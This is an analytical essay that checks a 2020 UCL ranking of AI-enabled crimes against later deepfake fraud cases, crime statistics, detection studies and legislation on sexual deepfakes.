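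Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which combined a broad list of risks with probabilities. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no new measures against them. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Even this forecast will be hard to check if governments take new measures, because it assumes there are none. The list is also less detailed than UCL's in places, with impersonation, blackmail and other scams in a single category.

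### Why nobody can score the ranking

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a deadline and a clear way to decide whether the event happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. The average score over many forecasts shows who did well.

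The UCL ranking has none of the three. "Impersonation is the most concerning crime" does not describe an event that could happen or fail to happen. The 15-year period applies to the whole exercise, and no crime has its own date. If phishing had cost victims far more than impersonation by 2035, a critic could say that the delegates got the order wrong, but a defender could reply that they were rating concern, not predicting total losses. A low number of cases would not prove the ranking wrong either. Delegates rated harm on the assumption that a crime would succeed, and a serious threat might produce few crimes if the warning led to effective prevention.

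Comparing the ranking's order with later statistics would require a common measure for stolen money, deaths in vehicle attacks and the loss of public trust caused by fake news.

Some of the predictions behind the ranking are easier to test than the ranking itself, including those about conversational fakes, individuals as targets and detection software. They have no probabilities attached, but later cases can provide evidence for or against them.

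## How far later deepfake fraud bore out the forecast

Five of the predictions about impersonation can be tested against later events. Delegates imagined criminals faking a relative on a video call, a voice to get into a secure system, and footage of a public figure. "AI-enabled future crime" added that individuals would be easier targets than institutions, and that changes in people's behaviour, rather than detection software, might be the only effective defence.

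### The main cases

The best-known frauds have mostly involved companies.

| Case | Method | Loss | Evidence that criminals used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, March 2019 | Phone call in the voice of the parent company's chief executive | $243,000 | Weak: the opinion of the firm's insurer |
| Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, early 2020 | Phone call in a director's voice, backed up by emails | $35 million | Moderate: investigators said so in a court filing but published no technical evidence |
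| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | Video conference with fake senior executives | $25 million | Strong: both the police and the company said so |
| Italian business people, February 2025 | Phone calls in the voice of the defence minister | Nearly €1 million from one victim, which police froze | Moderate to weak: it rests largely on how the voice sounded |
| Multinational company, Singapore, March 2025 | Video call with fake executives | $499,000, which police recovered | Fairly strong: the police said so |

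The energy firm's case happened a few weeks after the workshop, so the delegates could not have known about it, but it was public well before the paper came out. According to Mind Matters (2023), the caller had a slight German accent, like the real chief executive, and the money disappeared. Nobody published a recording or identified the software, and a good mimic could have made the same call.

Europol's 2022 report cited the $35 million case as an example of voice cloning. The fraud took place before the UCL paper appeared but became public only in 2021, so it could not have influenced the ranking either.

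In the most famous case, described in Northumbria University's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred the money after a video call with what seemed to be senior executives. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, and that the fake executives gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee. If so, the fraud needed only a scripted fake, which the UCL researchers thought was already possible in 2019. The case is weaker evidence for their other prediction, that fakes would become able to hold a conversation.

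### What the crime statistics count

Well-known cases don't show how common a crime is. The newest figures come from three reports. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers the banking industry. The City of London Police published the third, the annual assessment from Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting service.

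| Source | What it counts | Does it separate AI? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints from the public | Yes, if the complaint refers to AI | 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million |
| UK Finance, 2025 | Payment fraud confirmed by its members | No | 4.06 million cases of all kinds, with losses of £1.28 billion |
| Report Fraud, 2025-26 | Reports from victims | Yes, if the victim identified AI as a factor | 956 AI-related reports, with losses of £9.6 million |

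AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI and 4% of the losses. These shares may be too low, because victims cannot report a fake they never noticed. They may also be too high, because the total could include frauds that used no AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* describes it as covering schemes "referencing AI", which could include a bogus investment in an AI trading program, something closer to what the UCL paper called snake oil. The FBI had not used the AI label in earlier years, so its figures cannot show a trend.

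In Report Fraud's figures, reports that mentioned AI rose from 193 in 2024-25 to 956 in 2025-26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Part of the increase may reflect greater awareness of deepfakes, and Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025. The American losses are roughly 70 times the British ones, although the US has about five times as many people. Differences in how the American and British services collect and label reports probably explain much of that gap.

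Fraud statistics vary widely even when they don't single out AI. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) put investment fraud at £879.8 million, while UK Finance recorded £221.5 million. The police count losses reported by victims, and UK Finance counts bank payments its members have confirmed as fraudulent.

UK Finance has no category for AI-enabled fraud, but it counts several kinds of impersonation fraud, and these have been falling. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, to £55.5 million. Losses to fraudsters posing as a company's boss fell by 53%, to £5.6 million. There is no sign in these totals that voice cloning made the frauds much more successful. But deepfakes may have contributed to losses elsewhere. Investment scams, which sometimes use fake videos of celebrities, rose by 40%.

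Police and researchers are more certain that criminals use AI than of how often they do. Europol's 2025 threat assessment warned that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were enabling new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft. Burton's 2025 report for the Alan Turing Institute found evidence that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially, but called for better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that cases of serious harm were well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remained limited. Victims may be too embarrassed to come forward. Maras wrote in *AI crime* (2026) that "we don't really know" how pervasive such crime is.

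Surveys and projections by companies that sell fraud prevention do not fill this gap, because the companies benefit from alarming results and respondents often cannot tell whether a caller used AI. Some surveys, including the McAfee survey cited by Dean Russell, also count people who only know a victim, so one fraud can produce many positive answers.

IT Brief UK collected industry reactions to UK Finance's report. One commentator took the report as confirmation that AI-generated fraud was becoming the fastest-growing risk, but the report's figures have no AI category, so they cannot confirm this. Another cited a forecast that global losses to scams in which victims authorise the payment would reach $7.6 billion by 2028. That forecast covers scams with and without AI.

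Projections also depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. AI-related losses recorded by Report Fraud grew eightfold in a year. At that rate, they would reach £4.9 billion after three more years, almost four times all the payment fraud that UK Finance recorded in 2025.

### Relatives, secure systems and public figures

Criminals do pose as relatives, but usually by telephone, not on video as the delegates imagined. Victims told the FBI they lost more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. That is less than 1% of the AI-related losses. It is also unclear whether many of these callers used AI. Maras writes only that victims "claimed to have heard" their relatives' voices. The fraud is older than voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent might mistake a crying stranger for a grandchild.

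Delegates were right that older people would lose money, but AI does not seem to have made them a special target. People aged 60 and over accounted for 39% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, close to their 37% share of all reported losses.

The prediction about secure systems has held up less well in telephone banking, where it is easiest to check. UK losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance gave some of the credit to software that recognises customers' voices, though fewer people now bank by telephone. But criminals have found other ways into secure systems. The FBI describes applicants for remote jobs who use fake voices in online interviews, generally to gain access to the employer's network. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals have also imitated people's voices or faces to get login details from technical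 administrators.

Deepfakes of public figures turned out to be more useful for fraud than for politics. Criminals use AI-generated videos of celebrities and business leaders to advertise worthless investments, and investment fraud made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported by the FBI. The $632 million also includes scams in which AI only helped to write messages, so the share due to fake videos is unknown.

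There is less evidence of political manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. AI companies' investigations of influence campaigns found little sign that people had shared the material widely. So far, the UCL researchers seem to have been right to expect uncertain results from impersonation aimed at society.

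One case from 2025 combined two of the delegates' ideas. An impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers and two American politicians, and left some of them AI-generated voice messages. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.

### Individuals or companies

The Arup and Hong Kong losses do not refute the claim that individuals would be easier targets, because a large loss does not show that the fraud was easy. The FBI's figures are more comprehensive.

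| AI-related fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | Complaints | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 |
| Romance and distress scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 |

Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, cost more per case than the other two. Investment fraud, which mostly affects individuals, cost about 20 times as much in total. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because there are many more people than companies and, without a count of failed attempts, the losses don't show who is easier to deceive.

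"AI-enabled future crime" was less successful in using this claim to explain why profit was the lowest of impersonation's four scores. Fraudsters have made large sums by targeting many individuals, and they can take tens of millions of dollars from one company. In the UK, fraudsters posing as bosses took an average of £28,000 per case in 2025, but a single loss the size of Arup's would have been more than three times that year's total for this type of fraud.

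### Spotting fakes and stopping payments

UCL researchers later tested how well people could recognise fakes. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, 280 people each judged 20 faces and were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Advice on what to look for made no significant difference, and people were just as confident when they were wrong. Mai and colleagues played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who detected 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

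Both experiments used technology that is now old, and neither tested the impersonation of someone the participants knew. A fraud victim's familiarity with the real voice should help them spot a fake, but they aren't expecting one, which should make it harder to spot.

More recent fakes are more convincing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's 80% of the time, and other studies in which people identified deepfakes no better than chance. The 80% is not directly comparable with UCL's 73%, because Mai and colleagues asked whether speech was artificial, not whose voice it was. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot than sound alone, which may be one reason people posing as relatives mostly use the telephone.

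Later evidence supports the doubts about detection software in the 2020 paper. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, detection tools did about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard test collections. Warning labels are not a solution either. In another study, they raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

Changing customers' behaviour does seem to reduce fraud. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff have fallen by 60% since 2021, which UK Finance thinks is probably due to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. These teach customers that a bank will never ask them to move money to a "safe account", which protects them whether the caller's voice is real or cloned. Banks also check that the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. The UCL paper discussed detecting fakes and distrusting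 recordings in general, but checking the payment is often more practical than trying to tell whether a voice is real.

### The rest of the list

Evidence for the other crimes is uneven.

| Crime | Level of concern in 2020 | What has happened | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No well-documented attack | Weak: driverless cars are still uncommon |
| Tailored phishing | High | Criminals use AI to write convincing messages; 803 phishing complaints to the FBI mentioned AI | Good on capability, poor on frequency |
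| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | An attacker used AI to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion | Strong that attackers use AI, weak on whether attacks have increased |
| Stalking | Low | 763 harassment or stalking complaints to the FBI mentioned AI | Weak: complaints show little about how AI was used |
| Forgery | Low (last) | 63 complaints about counterfeits or copyright mentioned AI | Very weak: the category is much broader than forged art |

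*Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, describes phishing messages that refer to a victim's online history, much as the UCL researchers expected. But the 803 AI-related complaints were fewer than one in 200 of all phishing complaints to the FBI. Recipients can rarely tell whether AI wrote a message, so the true share could be far higher.

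Cyberattacks probably deserved a higher place in the ranking. Delegates were unsure whether criminals could carry them out, and the paper suggested that attackers might use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to probe many systems at once. In practice, attackers have used general-purpose AI models that can write code. The developer of one such model reported a largely automated intrusion in November 2025.

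It is too early to call the rating for driverless vehicles a mistake, because less than half of the paper's 15-year period has passed since its publication in August 2020.

### Sexual deepfakes

The most serious omission was the sexual deepfake, a fake nude or pornographic image of a real person. People were already using the technology this way by the time of the workshop in 2019. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic face swaps in 2017. The estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, which Bengio and colleagues still cite, dates from 2019.

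"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, have since made such images easy to produce. The vast majority of these apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said that someone had made sexual images of them without their consent, though victims may not know that an image exists, and others may wrongly suspect one. In the UK, 15% of adults say they have seen pornographic deepfakes.

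Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm caused by fake sexual images. The FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, some of which may have involved sexual images, with losses of only $2.9 million. A teenager may lose no money when classmates share a fake nude of them.

*AI-enabled future crime* found "no meaningful scope for operating at scale" in stalking, which helps to explain how the exercise could miss sexual deepfakes, since these also usually have one victim each. But a single app can serve thousands of users, each with a different victim, so the crime can spread widely even if no offender harms more than one person. The paper recognised that criminals could sell their techniques to one another, but it did not apply the same reasoning to abuse by large numbers of ordinary people.

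Lawmakers have since treated sexual deepfakes as a crime in their own right. Britain outlawed sharing them in the Online Safety Act 2023, and in 2025 passed a law against creating or requesting them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish them and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. According to Maras, a 2025 police operation involving 19 countries led to arrests of people linked to a platform that produced and distributed fake images of child abuse.
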